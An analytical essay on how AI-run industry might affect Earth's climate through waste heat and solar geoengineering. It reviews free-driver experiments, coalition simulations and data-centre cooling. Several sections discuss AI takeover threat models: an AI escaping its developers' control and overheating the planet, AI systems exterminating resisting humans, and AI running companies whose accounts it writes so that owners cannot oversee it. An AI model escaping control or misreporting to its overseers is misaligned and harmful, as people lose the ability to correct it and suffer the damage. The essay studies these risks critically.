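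The starting point for a self-reproducing industry is also uncertain. The last column of the table assumes that all of today's energy use doubles every year, but the first self-reproducing factories would use a tiny fraction of it. If they began with a thousandth, they would need ten extra years to reach today's total. This would give governments more time, although later growth would be just as fast.

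### Why the source of the energy matters

Fusion, fission and fossil fuels add heat to the planet because they release energy that would otherwise have remained stored in atoms or underground. Most of the sunlight that falls on a solar panel, however, would have warmed the ground anyway, and using that sunlight to run a computer first does not increase the total heat.

Solar power can still warm the planet if the panels are darker than the ground they cover, because they absorb light that would have been reflected back to space. Balbi and Lingam calculate that a perfectly black, perfectly efficient panel on a surface that had reflected 30% of the light would add about 0.3 watts of heat for each watt of power. Real panels turn only about a quarter of the light into electricity, so they need about four times the area and would add roughly 1.2 watts. A nuclear plant that turned a third of its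 heat into electricity would add three watts. Panels on dark ground or at sea would add much less than those in a bright desert.

The choice of energy source therefore affects how soon an industry would overheat the planet, but solar power also has a limit. According to the same simple formula, covering the whole Earth with perfectly black panels would warm it by about 27°C. It would also leave no room for farms or forests. Using mirrors in space to bring in more sunlight would add still more heat.

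Fusion has no such limit on land, which makes it the greater danger in the long run. Nachtrieb and Smith estimate how much energy fusion could supply from the oceans' deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. That would be enough to run an industry at 12,000 times today's energy use for about two million years, so fuel would not run out in time to protect the climate. But an industry that kept expanding would have a strong reason to move into orbit, where it could radiate its heat directly into space.

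### Factories that outlast people

The best-known version of the argument about heat comes from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. In the book's scenario, an AI system called Sable escapes its developers' control and eventually builds fusion reactors and tiny molecular machines. According to *Book review of 'If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies'* (Johnson, 2026), the story ends with the reactors multiplying until the Earth is too hot for people but not for factories. The oceans boil away as coolant, and the machines turn the rest of the planet into more factories, solar panels and computers.

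Sable heats the Earth by using as much energy as it can without its machines overheating, and people die as a side effect because they tolerate less heat. An AI system would not need to hate people or be particularly interested in the climate for this to happen.

In an online supplement, *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, Yudkowsky and Soares call the ending their best guess about what is physically possible. They admit the particular technologies are speculative, but are more confident that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) would push technology close to its physical limits.

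Industry could physically boil the oceans, but it would take a long time. Heating all the Earth's water to boiling point and turning it into steam would take about 3.7 × 10²⁷ joules. Even an industry using 12,000 times as much energy as today would need more than 500 years to release that much, and longer in practice because the planet would also be radiating heat away. Water is a good coolant because it absorbs a great deal of heat as it evaporates, but the steam would stay in the atmosphere and trap heat, so the planet as a whole would get little lasting cooling.

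The supplement cites *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (Freitas, 2000) for the idea that self-replicating machines could consume the living world. Freitas lists waste heat as one of the limits on how quickly they could do it. He allows 100 megajoules for chemically transforming each kilogram, so machines releasing 3.7 watts per square metre could process only a little over a kilogram of material per square metre each year, and working faster would release more heat. The AIs running an industry might therefore have to consider the planet's temperature for their own sake, even if they did not care about people.

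The argument is weaker as a prediction of what AI systems would do. Johnson repeats a criticism by another reviewer, Nina Panickssery, that the book confuses what could happen with what will happen. Factories could physically survive on a planet too hot for people, but that doesn't mean an AI system would want that many factories or would build them on Earth.

### Would machines want a different climate?

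People can die at a wet-bulb temperature of 35°C, but a factory with no workers could operate in much hotter air. Machines do not eat or breathe, and oxygen and moisture corrode many metals. Computers shed heat more easily in cold air, though the savings might be too small to justify changing the climate. An engineer designing a planet only for machines might well make it colder and drier than Earth, with less oxygen.

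Because machines can tolerate conditions that people cannot, an AI-run industry could endanger people simply by growing carelessly. But tolerating a hotter planet would give it no reason to heat the planet on purpose. It would have to prefer a different climate strongly enough to pay for the change. An industry that owned both data centres and solar farms would also have to weigh the effects of SAI on each, since cooler air might help the data centres but dimmer sunlight would reduce the solar farms' output.

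*Would "artificial superintelligence" lead to the end of life on Earth?* (Torres, 2022) argues more generally that more resources would help an AI system achieve almost any goal, and that the system could destroy ecosystems while acquiring them. Torres therefore describes superintelligence as an environmental risk to all life as well as a risk to people, and argues that even a low probability of such a loss would justify a protest movement like Extinction Rebellion.

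The examples in that argument involve a system that pursues one goal without limit. In one, a system told to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, turns the whole planet into a computer. A system that worked within a fixed budget, or stopped once it had a proof, would not need so much hardware.

Almost nobody has argued in detail that AI systems would deliberately cool the planet, and the idea appears mainly in passing remarks. Critch and Torres describe the loss of land, water, oxygen and living things, and Yudkowsky and Soares describe a planet that gets hotter. Anyone who wants to argue that AI systems would deliberately cool the planet has to build most of the case from the physics of machines and the free-driver model.

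Waste heat may be the best reason for AI-run industry to use solar geoengineering. Balbi and Lingam briefly mention that a growing civilisation could offset its heat by putting aerosols in the atmosphere, building sunshades in space or even moving its planet further from its star. To cancel the heat from a hundredfold rise in energy use, the Earth would have to reflect about 1.1% more of the incoming sunlight. Some studies of stratospheric aerosol injection assume a cost of $45–50 billion a year for each watt per square metre of cooling. At that rate, cancelling the heat would cost roughly $170–185 billion a year, a small expense for an economy using 100 times as much energy as today's.

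A thousandfold rise would require the Earth to reflect about 11% more sunlight. That is far beyond any programme discussed so far, even before allowing for sulphate's diminishing returns. The cooling would also have to grow as fast as the industry did, and stopping it while the factories kept running would cause termination shock.

An industry that was indifferent to heat might leave cooling the planet to people. If factories could tolerate 40°C and people could not, people would be the free drivers, provided they still controlled enough aircraft and the heat was still small enough to offset. An industry would become the free driver only if it wanted a cooler planet than people did. Its waste heat would give it a reason to cancel the warming it had caused, but not to cool the planet further.

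## The view that AI systems would keep Earth cool or leave its climate alone

An industry that used solar geoengineering only to cancel its own heat would leave people with roughly the climate they have now. Some writers are more hopeful. The scientist James Lovelock expected intelligent machines to protect the climate because they would need it too. Others think AI systems would gain little by wrecking it, since industry could grow almost as fast in space. Ordinary economics also gives reason for optimism, because people own today's companies and want a liveable planet.

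### Lovelock's shared interest

Lovelock, a British chemist and inventor, and the biologist Lynn Margulis developed the Gaia hypothesis in the 1970s, the idea that living things and their surroundings form a single system that keeps the Earth fit for life. According to Lovelock, the Sun has become 20% brighter over 3.5 billion years, enough to heat the surface to 50°C and sterilise it. He thought living things had prevented this, partly by drawing carbon dioxide out of the air.

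In 1983 Lovelock and Andrew Watson built a computer model called Daisyworld to show how such regulation could arise without planning. According to a review of Lovelock's last book in the London Review of Books, black daisies absorb sunlight, so they thrive on a cold planet and warm it. As the planet heats up, white daisies spread and cool it by reflecting sunlight. The temperature stays steady because any daisy that makes the planet too hot or too cold for itself dies back.

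That last book, *Novacene* (2019), adds AI to the system. It predicts electronic beings that design and build themselves, which Lovelock calls cyborgs although they contain no flesh. They would live under the same brightening Sun and need temperatures similar to ours. *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (Lovelock, 2020), an extract from the book, argues that they would need people and other living things, "initially at least", to keep regulating the climate, and so would have no reason to fight us.

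He also expected them to act on the climate directly. In the Science Focus interview *James Lovelock*, he suggested that they might put up mirrors to reflect sunlight, and said that geoengineering would be well within their capability. Lovelock's cyborgs could therefore become free drivers, though he thought they would cooperate with the rest of life.

The brightening Sun gives AI systems little reason to keep Earth cool any time soon. At the average rate Lovelock gives, Earth absorbs about 1.2 watts per square metre more sunlight every 100 million years. The Sun would take some 300 million years to add as much heat as a hundredfold rise in energy use, which industry could reach in seven years if its energy use doubled annually. If people and machines ever do unite against overheating, the heat will probably come from greenhouse gases or from the machines themselves.

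### Where the interests of machines and people part

Lovelock's argument works only if machines and people have similar temperature limits. *What Can We Learn from James Lovelock's latest book Novacene*, an Earth Day essay, reports his view that heating would become irreversible if the planet's temperature reached 47°C, and perhaps well before that. Today's average is about 15°C, so machines that cared only about avoiding 47°C could accept 32°C of warming. By the simple formula for waste heat, they could use about 3,300 times as much energy as people do now, which is three times the level at which large regions would become uninhabitable for people.

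The Daisyworld model gives a reason to doubt that AI systems would keep Earth cool. Its temperature is regulated because overheating harms the daisies that cause it. The heat from a factory that runs well at 40°C would harm people long before it impaired the factory, so the feedback would begin too late to help them.

Scientists also dispute whether the Earth regulates itself in the way Lovelock believed. According to the London Review of Books, Watson, his partner on Daisyworld, came to favour the explanation that complex life could only have evolved on a planet whose climate happened to stay stable, so any observers will find that their planet's past climate was stable. If Watson is right, we can learn little from the Earth's record about whether the climate would survive the arrival of a powerful new kind of industry.

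Machines might also cool the planet without relying on living things, for instance with SAI. The sea would then keep acidifying, which would affect fish and farmers much more than computers. Lovelock saw part of this problem. According to the Earth Day essay, *Novacene* allows that cyborgs might question why they should stay on Earth, or might replace plants with electronic light collectors, which would reduce the oxygen in the air. Regulation of the planet would then no longer serve only our kind of life.

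Even machines that protected living things might not leave people in charge. Lovelock expected cyborgs to see us as we see plants, and thought they might exhibit collections of live humans. The London Review of Books adds that it isn't clear why controlling the climate would require humans at all. Forests and plankton take up carbon dioxide whether or not people are present.

The temperature that suited the living world might not suit people either. Lovelock held that the ocean is almost lifeless where it is warmer than 15°C, and that a cool Earth therefore has more life. He also wrote that the need to ensure Gaia's survival, not the selfish needs of humans or any other intelligent species, would determine the future. A machine that took these views literally might cool the planet further than most governments wanted. It would then be a free driver, and cold countries would lose their harvests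 despite its good intentions.

### How much time overheating the Earth would save

AI systems with no interest in the climate might still leave it alone if they gained little from damaging it. The main thing they could gain is faster industrial growth. Industry would start on Earth, where the mines and factories already are, and limiting its heat would slow that growth until it could expand elsewhere.

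In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that after AI systems had seized nearly all power, keeping people alive would probably delay the systems' industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Avoiding catastrophic damage to the Earth would require the systems to give up more. But if they meant to spread through space, they would probably still lose less than a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach, because those resources are so vast and a short delay puts so few of them out of reach.

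The length of the delay depends on how quickly industry can grow in orbit. Suppose industry stops expanding on Earth at 100 times today's energy use, when a thousandth of its capacity is in space. The part in space then needs about ten doublings to match the part on Earth, which takes ten months if capacity doubles every month and ten years if it doubles every year. *The Industrial Explosion* notes that the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, and tentatively suggests about one year for robots that build one another with present technology. A delay of days or weeks therefore assumes much better machines than that, or a large head start in space. Companies already plan to put data centres in orbit, but these cannot build more data centres.

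The argument also depends on AI systems being extremely patient. Greenblatt says it could fail if a system would lose much more than a millionth of what it values by waiting a month. An investor who discounts the future at 5% a year loses about 0.4% of an investment's value by waiting that long, which is 4,000 times the threshold. AI systems trained to run businesses might well develop similar impatience. Greenblatt replies that impatient systems would be less likely to attempt a takeover, since most of the reward would come later, and more likely to accept a deal with people. That makes the worst case less likely, but it does not help if impatient systems gain control gradually through ordinary business.

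### Why racing changes the cost

A delay that makes almost no difference to a lone actor can be ruinous for one with rivals. Suppose two AI-run industries of equal size double every year and will eventually divide the resources of space in proportion to their size. If only one pauses its growth for a year to protect the climate, its share falls from a half to a third. A ten-year pause would reduce its share to about a thousandth.

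If both paused together, each would keep its half and lose very little by waiting, so both would gain a great deal from an agreement. Many people who expect advanced AI also expect it to bring better ways to negotiate and make binding promises. On this view, the world would have settled its major conflicts before anyone could boil the oceans.

That is possible, but it assumes that the tools for making peace exist before the factories are built. Each side would also have to check on the other, which might be fairly easy on Earth because satellites can measure the infrared radiation that hot factories give off. It would be harder to know what a rival was building further out in space, where a secret lead could make the agreement worthless.

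The number of actors matters too. Greenblatt points out that if even some AI systems want to expand quickly, a fast expansion will happen unless the systems coordinate or the others stop it. Ten careful industries could not protect the climate from an eleventh that doubled every year unless they used force or paid for enough cooling to offset its heat.

### Whether AI systems would pay a small price for people

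A system that placed no value on people or the Earth might not make even a tiny sacrifice for them. The argument therefore also depends on AI systems still giving some weight to human preferences. Greenblatt thinks there is perhaps an 85% chance that AI systems would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either for its own sake or because someone else, possibly an alien civilisation, would reward them for it.

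In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that a superintelligence would leave the Earth its sunlight just because the amount is small. The Earth intercepts about 0.000000045% of the Sun's light. For a superintelligence that had surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, leaving a gap for the Earth would be like Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, giving a stranger $77. Yudkowsky argues that Arnault would refuse, even though the sum is trivial to him.

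The disagreement is about how a system that cares only slightly about the Earth would act. It might set aside a small share of its resources for things it mildly values, as a rich country sets aside land for national parks. In that case, a billionth of its resources would be enough to save the Earth. Or it might compare the Earth with what else it could get for the same resources. A billionth of everything within reach could be an entire galaxy, and a system that mildly preferred the galaxy would always choose it. People behave in both ways, and nobody knows which way advanced AI systems would behave.

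Greenblatt notes that an AI system with only a very small motive to keep people alive might move them into shelters, then boil the oceans and destroy the living world outside. The system could keep people alive without preserving the Earth's climate, which would take more resources. Greenblatt puts the chance that industrial expansion would kill a large fraction of people at about 25%, given an AI takeover. The chance that it would ruin the climate must be higher, because it also includes the cases in which people survive indoors. Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative, so the 25% figure is best read as one informed person's guess.

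Levin, replying to Greenblatt, thinks people are unlikely to die passively as a side effect of industrial growth. In Levin's view, people faced with boiling oceans would fight, and either they would defeat the AI early or it would exterminate them to remove the threat.

Levin's argument suggests a reason AI systems could choose not to heat the planet. While people can still destroy power plants and factories, a system that heated the planet would risk a war, and it would lose less by holding back. Human preferences would then count whether or not the AI cared about them, but only as long as people had the power to defend them.

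### While people own the industry

All of this concerns AI systems that have already escaped human control. The case for expecting restraint is much stronger before that point. AI systems might make nearly every decision in a company and still work for shareholders who could replace them, and governments could still fine or close the business. Those shareholders depend on a climate that allows them to grow food and tolerate the summers. Little has been written about how ownership would affect an AI-run industry's treatment of the climate, so the argument rests mainly on ordinary economics. The nearest published remark is in a discussion of *On Eating the Sun*, about whether a future civilisation would dismantle the Sun. One participant says there is no way to get 51% of people to vote for bulldozing the Earth and killing their own biological bodies.

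Shareholders' self-interest alone does not protect the climate, because each company's heat does its own shareholders very little harm. Broad ownership helps somewhat. Suppose an AI company could gain $100 billion by overheating the planet, at a cost of $300 billion to farms, ports and insurers. A pension fund that owned 1% of every company would lose $2 billion overall and vote against the plan. A founder who owned a fifth of the AI company and nothing else would gain $20 billion. Both calculations leave out the losses of people who own no shares, which only governments are likely to consider.

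Shareholders also vote by wealth. In the earlier example of five actors with equal populations, the one that wanted 3°C of cooling would win every vote if it held more than half the shares. An industry that served its owners perfectly could still be a free driver on their behalf. But the temperature would probably stay within a range that some group of people could live with.

Owners could lose effective control without losing their shares. If the AI systems running a company also wrote its accounts, forecast its effects on the climate and advised the board, the owners might keep receiving dividends for years without being able to judge what the company was doing. They could still measure temperatures, but because the oceans warm slowly, much of the damage would appear only after the factories were built. By then the owners might rely on income from the factories, and their governments on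 the tax revenue.

The ownership argument fails once the owners can no longer replace the AI systems in charge, even if they still legally own the company. Those systems would no longer answer to anyone who needed a liveable climate. What happened next would depend on how patient the systems were, whether they had rivals and whether they cared about more than keeping people alive.

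## Do people and states behave as the free-driver model predicts?

The free-driver model needs to be tested against human behavior before it is applied to AI systems. Weitzman derived it from assumptions about what countries want, and Horton's case against it relies largely on judgments about how governments would react. Economists have since had students play it as a game for money and simulated what more than a thousand possible coalitions would do. Governments and private groups have also had years to try geoengineering themselves.

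### Students playing for money

Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues reported the first laboratory test of the model in *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty* (2020). They put 144 undergraduates at the University of Bologna in teams of two, with each team representing a country. The instructions didn't mention the climate. Each team chose how many units to "produce", and the group's total production stood for global cooling.

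Every team received 150 tokens a round and had an ideal total of 2, 6 or 10 units. If the group's total was G, a team that produced g units and had an ideal of G* earned

150 − 4g − 10|G − G*|.

Each unit cost 4 tokens to produce, and a team lost 10 tokens for every unit the total was above or below its ideal. A team that wanted a higher total would therefore gain even if it paid for the extra units alone, which is Barrett's condition for acting unilaterally.

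The teams played 10 rounds in pairs and then 15 rounds in groups of six, in which two teams shared each ideal amount. A group of six earns the most, 716 tokens a round, when its total is 6 units. The free-driver model predicts a total of 10 units, all provided by the two teams that want the most.

The groups averaged 9.8 units. The two teams that wanted 10 units supplied 86% of the effort, and in 37% of cases they split the cost exactly. The groups earned 82% of the maximum, slightly less than the 87% the model predicts.

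In half of the sessions, teams could also produce negative amounts, which cancelled other teams' production and represented counter-geoengineering. In theory, the teams that wanted 10 would produce as much as they could, those that wanted 2 would cancel as much as they could, and the teams in the middle would bring the total to 6. This total would be the best for the group, but the teams would waste about a third of their possible earnings working against each other.

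The average total was 5.97, almost exactly as predicted, but totals varied widely. The total was exactly 6 in only 4.4% of cases, zero or less in about 23%, and at least 15 in about 16%. The groups earned just 34% of the best possible amount.

The table shows average earnings per round. The payoff formula gives the first three rows, and the last two are what happened in Bologna.

| Outcome in a group of six | Each team wanting 2 | Each team wanting 6 | Each team wanting 10 | Whole group |
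|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody produces anything | 130 | 90 | 50 | 540 |
| Total of 6, produced by the teams wanting 10 | 110 | 150 | 98 | 716 |
| Free driving, as predicted | 70 | 110 | 130 | 620 |
| Observed, production only | 70 | 109 | 115 | about 586 |
| Observed, with counter-geoengineering | 33 | 67 | 23 | about 246 |

Free driving was better for these groups than doing nothing. In the earlier example of five actors, it was worse than doing nothing because one actor wanted twice as much cooling as anyone else. A third of the Bologna teams wanted the highest total, so free driving satisfied a larger share of them. The experiment supports the model's prediction about who sets the temperature, but how much harm free driving does depends on preferences that the researchers chose.

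With counter-geoengineering, even the would-be free drivers earned less than half of what they would have earned if nobody had produced anything. A government that foresaw such a contest would have good reason to agree to abstain, which is consistent with the restraint argument. The students could not talk to other teams or sign agreements, so the experiment did not test whether governments would reach such an agreement.

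Groups lost 44% of their possible earnings by missing the best total, a problem the theory did not account for. Escalation cost them 22%, less than predicted. Abatayo and colleagues suggest that teams tried to prevent escalation by avoiding extreme efforts, which made their choices harder for others to predict. In pairs, where each team had only one opponent to guess about, missing the best total cost just 8%. The swings shrank as the students gained experience but never disappeared, and governments would have no practice rounds.

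### Would others contribute, or pay the free driver to stop?

Cherry, Kroll and colleagues (2024), in *Solar Geoengineering, Free-Driving and Conflict*, repeated the game with 192 students at the University of Wyoming. They used groups of three individuals instead of teams, and reshuffled the groups every round so nobody could build a reputation. The average total was 10.01, again far above the best total of 6.

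However, the students reached it in a different way. The free driver, who wanted 10 units, supplied only 6.4 on average, while the player who wanted 6 supplied 2.4 and the player who wanted 2 supplied 1.2. According to the theory, those two should have supplied nothing, because the free driver can offset whatever they add by producing less. The free driver did offset almost exactly what they supplied.

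Several countries could therefore cool the world too much between them. This would complicate the restraint argument, because other governments would find it harder to punish a free driver if several of them had contributed to the same programme.

When only the largest contribution counted, as might happen if one country's fleet did nearly all the cooling, the player who wanted 10 units supplied 9.1. The other two still paid for a combined 6.4 units, and nearly all of that money was wasted. Giving the players unequal budgets reduced the average total from 10.01 to 9.15, mainly because the players who wanted less cooling contributed less. With counter-geoengineering, groups earned between 25% and 50% of the maximum possible, so the heavy losses in Bologna were probably not a fluke.

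Paying the free driver to stop should work in theory. *Strategic dimensions of solar geoengineering* (Heyen and Tavoni, 2024) reviews a model in which the countries harmed by free driving would gain enough from cooperation to compensate the free drivers in full. *Governing Climate Geoengineering* (Ghidoni, Abatayo and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea by adding payments to the Bologna game.

In a group of six, reducing the total from 10 to 6 would cost the two teams that wanted 10 a combined 64 tokens, after subtracting what they saved on production. Each of the other four teams would gain 40 tokens. One team's gain was too small to compensate for that loss, but any two teams' gains were enough, so each of the four had a reason to wait for two others to pay.

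When any team could make any offer to any other, the average total fell only from 9.8 to 9.5, a difference that could easily be chance. In a simpler version, the teams wanting 10 could only receive offers, and the others had to choose from a few fixed amounts. The average total fell to 8.2 in this version, and the best total of 6 became almost as common as 10. Further tests suggested that the shorter list of possible offers caused most of the difference.

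Even in the simpler version, payments went through only 28% of the time in groups of six, compared with 48% in pairs. Many offers would have left one side worse off, and teams passed up some that would have helped both. Offers in the experiment were binding, unlike most promises between governments. But the students could not discuss their offers with other teams, whereas diplomats can talk for months before making one.

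Countries that fear geoengineering could reduce the need for it by cutting emissions. Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy (March 2026), in *Climate Intervention and Mitigation*, ran an experiment in which players could cut emissions as well as use geoengineering. Players who stood to gain most from geoengineering tended to cut less, while those it could harm cut more to reduce its role. The free-driver model leaves out this response. But emission cuts take decades to change the temperature, so they would do little to restrain a state that had already decided to deploy.

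The experiments show fairly convincingly that people given a free driver's incentives will mostly act on them. Because the researchers set the payoffs, the experiments cannot show that any state has those incentives. A unit of unwanted cooling cost a Bologna team about five euro cents, and no team could impose sanctions or bomb an airbase. Abatayo and colleagues acknowledge that the threat of military action might limit free driving. If governments come to see solar geoengineering as an instrument of power, as Möller and Young argue they may, their incentives would also depend on more than the temperature.

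### Simulated coalitions

Simulations use estimates of what real countries would gain or lose instead of invented payoffs. Andreoni and colleagues combined an economic model of 155 countries with a simplified climate model that predicts how SAI at different latitudes would affect each country's temperature and rainfall. They formed small coalitions from the 20 largest countries by population or economic output. Each coalition had to include at least one of the United States, China, India and Brazil, which they assumed were the only countries able to develop SAI independently. This left 438,204 possible coalitions, from which they drew a representative sample for 1,833 scenarios.

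The simulations assume that every coalition chooses whatever is best for its members, so they cannot show whether governments would behave as free drivers. They do show how much harm would follow if governments did, and that harm varies widely depending on which coalition controls the geoengineering. Coalitions whose people live, on average, between the equator and 15° north would keep the world's economic losses in 2100 no higher than if emission cuts had limited warming to 1.5°C. A small group acting in its own interest could therefore produce a result close to the best for the world.

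Coalitions that include two or more of the four powers also tend to improve world welfare, but those that pair the United States and China are an exception. This counts against the proposal that those two countries settle the matter between them. *Identifying characteristics of effective geoengineering coalitions* (Andreoni, 2025) gives a likely reason, based on an earlier set of about 1,000 coalitions. Northern coalitions tend to inject particles only in their own hemisphere, which causes large damage in the other. If a rule required equal injection on both sides of the equator, coalitions could differ only in how much they injected, and the risk would fall considerably. An agreement between the United States and China might therefore do more good by specifying where to inject particles than by setting a target temperature.

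The researchers had not yet tested whether the coalitions would hold together. Andreoni expects the coalitions that are best for the world to be less stable. If so, the equatorial coalitions that produced reassuring results might never form or might soon break up.

Rickels and colleagues tried to predict which coalition would form, and concluded that it would probably choose a level of cooling close to the best for the world economy. They reasoned that several countries would have strong incentives to join so they could prevent excessive cooling, and that only a level near the global best would create enough gains to compensate the losers. But they assumed that the world would accept only a programme with a net global benefit. That assumption largely rules out free driving from the start, even though they found nine countries that would gain by cooling the planet further on their own.

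### When a threat is enough

Hartzmark and Shue explore what would happen if a threat to deploy were as effective as deployment. Their paper, *The Geoengineering Put*, takes its name from a financial contract that limits an investor's losses, much as the option of cooling the planet would limit climate damage. In the model, either a vulnerable country or others hoping to forestall it run a programme that keeps warming from exceeding 2°C. The amount of cooling, in degrees, is

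g = max(0, 2.3 × log₂(S/280) − 2),

where S is the concentration of carbon dioxide in parts per million. The concentration is now about 427, which gives 1.4°C of warming in the model and no cooling. A programme would begin at about 512, and at 600 it would have to cool the planet by about 0.5°C. If carbon dioxide keeps rising by about 3 parts per million a year, the programme would begin in a little under 30 years.

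This rule is an assumption. Hartzmark and Shue do not model the negotiations in which other countries would decide that the threat was real, so their results show what would follow if the rule worked. The students in Bologna had trouble coordinating even on a simple payment to prevent free driving, so there is some reason to doubt that governments would coordinate smoothly on a programme. The two problems differ, however, because a joint programme needs only a few capable states to take part, and those states would help choose where the particles went.

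ECGI's *Cooling the planet on credit*, a summary by the same two economists, describes SAI as within the technical and financial reach of many countries. Horton, Smith and Keith list only ten capable states. If the shorter list is right, a threat to deploy SAI would be credible only from one of those states or from a country with a powerful ally.

The threat of geoengineering could affect behaviour long before anyone deployed it. Under the model's main assumptions, the expectation of geoengineering raises the present value of fossil-fuel companies by 6.5% and lowers the best carbon tax by about 3.4%. Hartzmark and Shue suggest that this might help explain why such companies are worth so much and carbon taxes are so low. If investors were betting on a free driver, that would be evidence that the threat is credible, but the 6.5% comes from a calculation rather than from market prices. Free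 riding and political lobbying explain low carbon taxes at least as well.

### What governments and private groups have done

No state is known to have deployed SAI on a large scale. Universities, small companies and one Canadian village have come closest to acting unilaterally, but on a scale far too small to change the world's temperature.

Dykema, Keith and colleagues (2014), in *Stratospheric controlled perturbation experiment*, proposed Harvard's SCoPEx experiment because laboratory work and computer models could miss unknown chemical reactions in the stratosphere. The planned release was physically trivial, so the opponents who helped stop the experiment objected mainly to what the research might lead to and to who had approved it. They succeeded against a university that cared about its reputation and needed other people's cooperation. A government facing mass deaths from heat might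 be much less sensitive to such objections.

The startup Make Sunsets launched its first balloons without asking anyone's permission. Each carried a few grams of sulphur dioxide and no instruments to show whether it had reached the stratosphere. Mexico announced its planned ban within weeks of the first press reports. The company moved its launches to the United States, where it sells "cooling credits" to fund them. In 2025 the US Environmental Protection Agency demanded information about what it was releasing. Governments can evidently react quickly to a very small intrusion, but a startup is much easier to confront than another country's air force.

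The largest release was in July 2012, when the Haida Salmon Restoration Corporation, a company funded by the Indigenous village of Old Massett, spread about 100 tonnes of iron sulphate in the Pacific off western Canada. The company hoped the iron would feed plankton, which would increase salmon stocks and absorb carbon dioxide, for which it could sell carbon credits. Canadian officials investigated and searched its offices the following year, long after the iron had dispersed.

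Although this was ocean fertilisation, not solar geoengineering, it is probably the clearest case of a group altering a shared environment for local benefit without international consent. It also shows how a deployer can act first and face the authorities later when the job takes a single shipload of iron. That approach would not work for SAI, which needs thousands of flights every year.

Stardust has been more cautious. Young (2026), in *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*, reports that its total funding had reached $75 million by September 2026. The company says it is doing research and development, not deployment, and it is seeking a regulatory framework and possible contracts from the American government.

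Its scientists have also worked on laboratory studies such as *Uptake of stratospheric species on minerals proposed for stratospheric aerosol injection* (2026). One of its consultants, the lawyer Matthew Waxman, contributed to *From Particles to Policy* (2026), which considers how several states could coordinate SAI. The best-funded private company in the field is thus preparing to sell to states, as we would expect if companies could not carry out large-scale deployment alone.

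The table compares these efforts with a programme large enough for 1°C of cooling, which would need just under 10 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide and $18 billion a year, according to the earlier estimates.

| Project | Amount | Compared with a large programme |
|---|---|---|
| SCoPEx | A few kilograms planned, none released | Less than a billionth of a year's supply |
| Make Sunsets' first balloons | A few grams of sulphur dioxide each | Less than a trillionth of a year's supply |
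| Iron off western Canada | About 100 tonnes of iron sulphate | At most 0.004% of a year's carbon dioxide emissions |
| Stardust | $75 million raised | About 0.4% of one year's cost |

The figure for iron is an upper limit because it assumes that each atom of iron led plankton to carry 100,000 atoms of carbon into the deep ocean, far more than field trials have found. Even on that assumption, the project would have removed only about 1.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, while the world emits about 40 billion tonnes a year.

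None of these actors could have set the world's temperature, so their conduct is weak evidence about free driving. It fits the unilateralist's curse better. Many people could have released a few grams of sulphur or a shipload of iron, but only the few who thought it worthwhile did.

### Why no state has deployed

Critics of the free-driver model can point out that solar geoengineering has looked cheap for decades and that no government has used it. Hartzmark and Shue's calculations strengthen this objection because, of the deployment rules they compare, starting immediately and preventing all further warming is best for world welfare. They acknowledge that nobody is doing this and suggest that frictions outside their model may be the reason.

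Those frictions could be the penalties for acting alone that Horton describes for SRM360, or they could be more ordinary obstacles. Governments often neglect cheap ways to prevent large harms, and a leader who deployed SAI would probably be blamed for every flood and failed harvest that followed. If such obstacles are permanent, the free-driver model does not correctly predict how states behave, even though it did so for students.

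Defenders of the model can reply that no state has yet had a strong enough reason to act. The hottest regions have not yet suffered prolonged lethal combinations of heat and humidity. The nine countries that Rickels and colleagues identified would gain from acting alone in 2050 and 2060, not today. The purpose-built aircraft do not exist, and existing jets would do less for the hot countries with the most to gain.

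The lack of deployment so far is weak evidence against the free-driver model. Suppose someone gives the model a 50% chance of being right and thinks that, if it is right, there was only a 10% chance that a state would have deployed by now. Seeing no deployment should lower their confidence in the model to about 47%. If the chance of deployment had been 50%, their confidence should fall to 33%. The smaller change seems more reasonable, because warming has only recently reached about 1.4°C and nobody has built the aircraft fleet needed for deployment.

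Preparations would be more revealing than deployment. Large new aircraft usually take most of a decade to develop, so a government that wanted to meet Smith's start date of 2035 would have to order them soon. No government has announced an order. If hot countries suffer repeated mass deaths from heat and still show no interest in the aircraft, the free-driver model will look much weaker. If one starts building a fleet, the next question will be whether it seeks partners before flights begin, as Horton expects, or only afterward.

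## Would cooling the planet pay for an AI industry?

A hot country might build a fleet of aircraft to cool the planet and keep its people alive. An AI-run industry would need a different reason, most obviously to spend less on cooling its computers. As in Barrett's test for states, the industry's own gain would have to exceed the full cost of cooling the planet.

Nobody seems to have published this comparison for data centres, so the calculations below are original. Most inputs are published estimates, and any assumptions are labelled.

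### How data centres shed heat

Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat. *Pursuing a hierarchical taxonomy in a water-cooled data center room* describes a traditional data centre, where air handlers send cold air to the fronts of the server racks and hot air leaves from the backs. The newest AI chips give off too much heat for air to remove efficiently, so many operators now pump liquid through metal plates pressed against the chips.

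The heat then has to leave the building. A cooling tower removes it by evaporating water, and a dry cooler blows outdoor air over pipes, like a car radiator. When the weather is too warm for either to provide enough cooling alone, the operator turns on a chiller, which is a large refrigerator.

Chillers use most of the extra electricity. *The global energy impact of raising the space temperature* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2023) modelled air-cooled data centres in 57 cities. With a chiller running, one unit of electricity removed three to five units of heat, compared with about 11 without it. Cooling 100 megawatts of computers would take 20 to 33 megawatts with a chiller and about 9 without. Outdoor temperature matters mainly because it determines how many hours a year the chiller has to run.

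According to the International Energy Agency's *Energy demand from AI*, cooling uses about 7% of the electricity in an efficient large data centre and over 30% in a less efficient company data centre. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that a data centre cooled with outdoor air needs 5% to 40% more electricity than its computers alone, depending on the weather.

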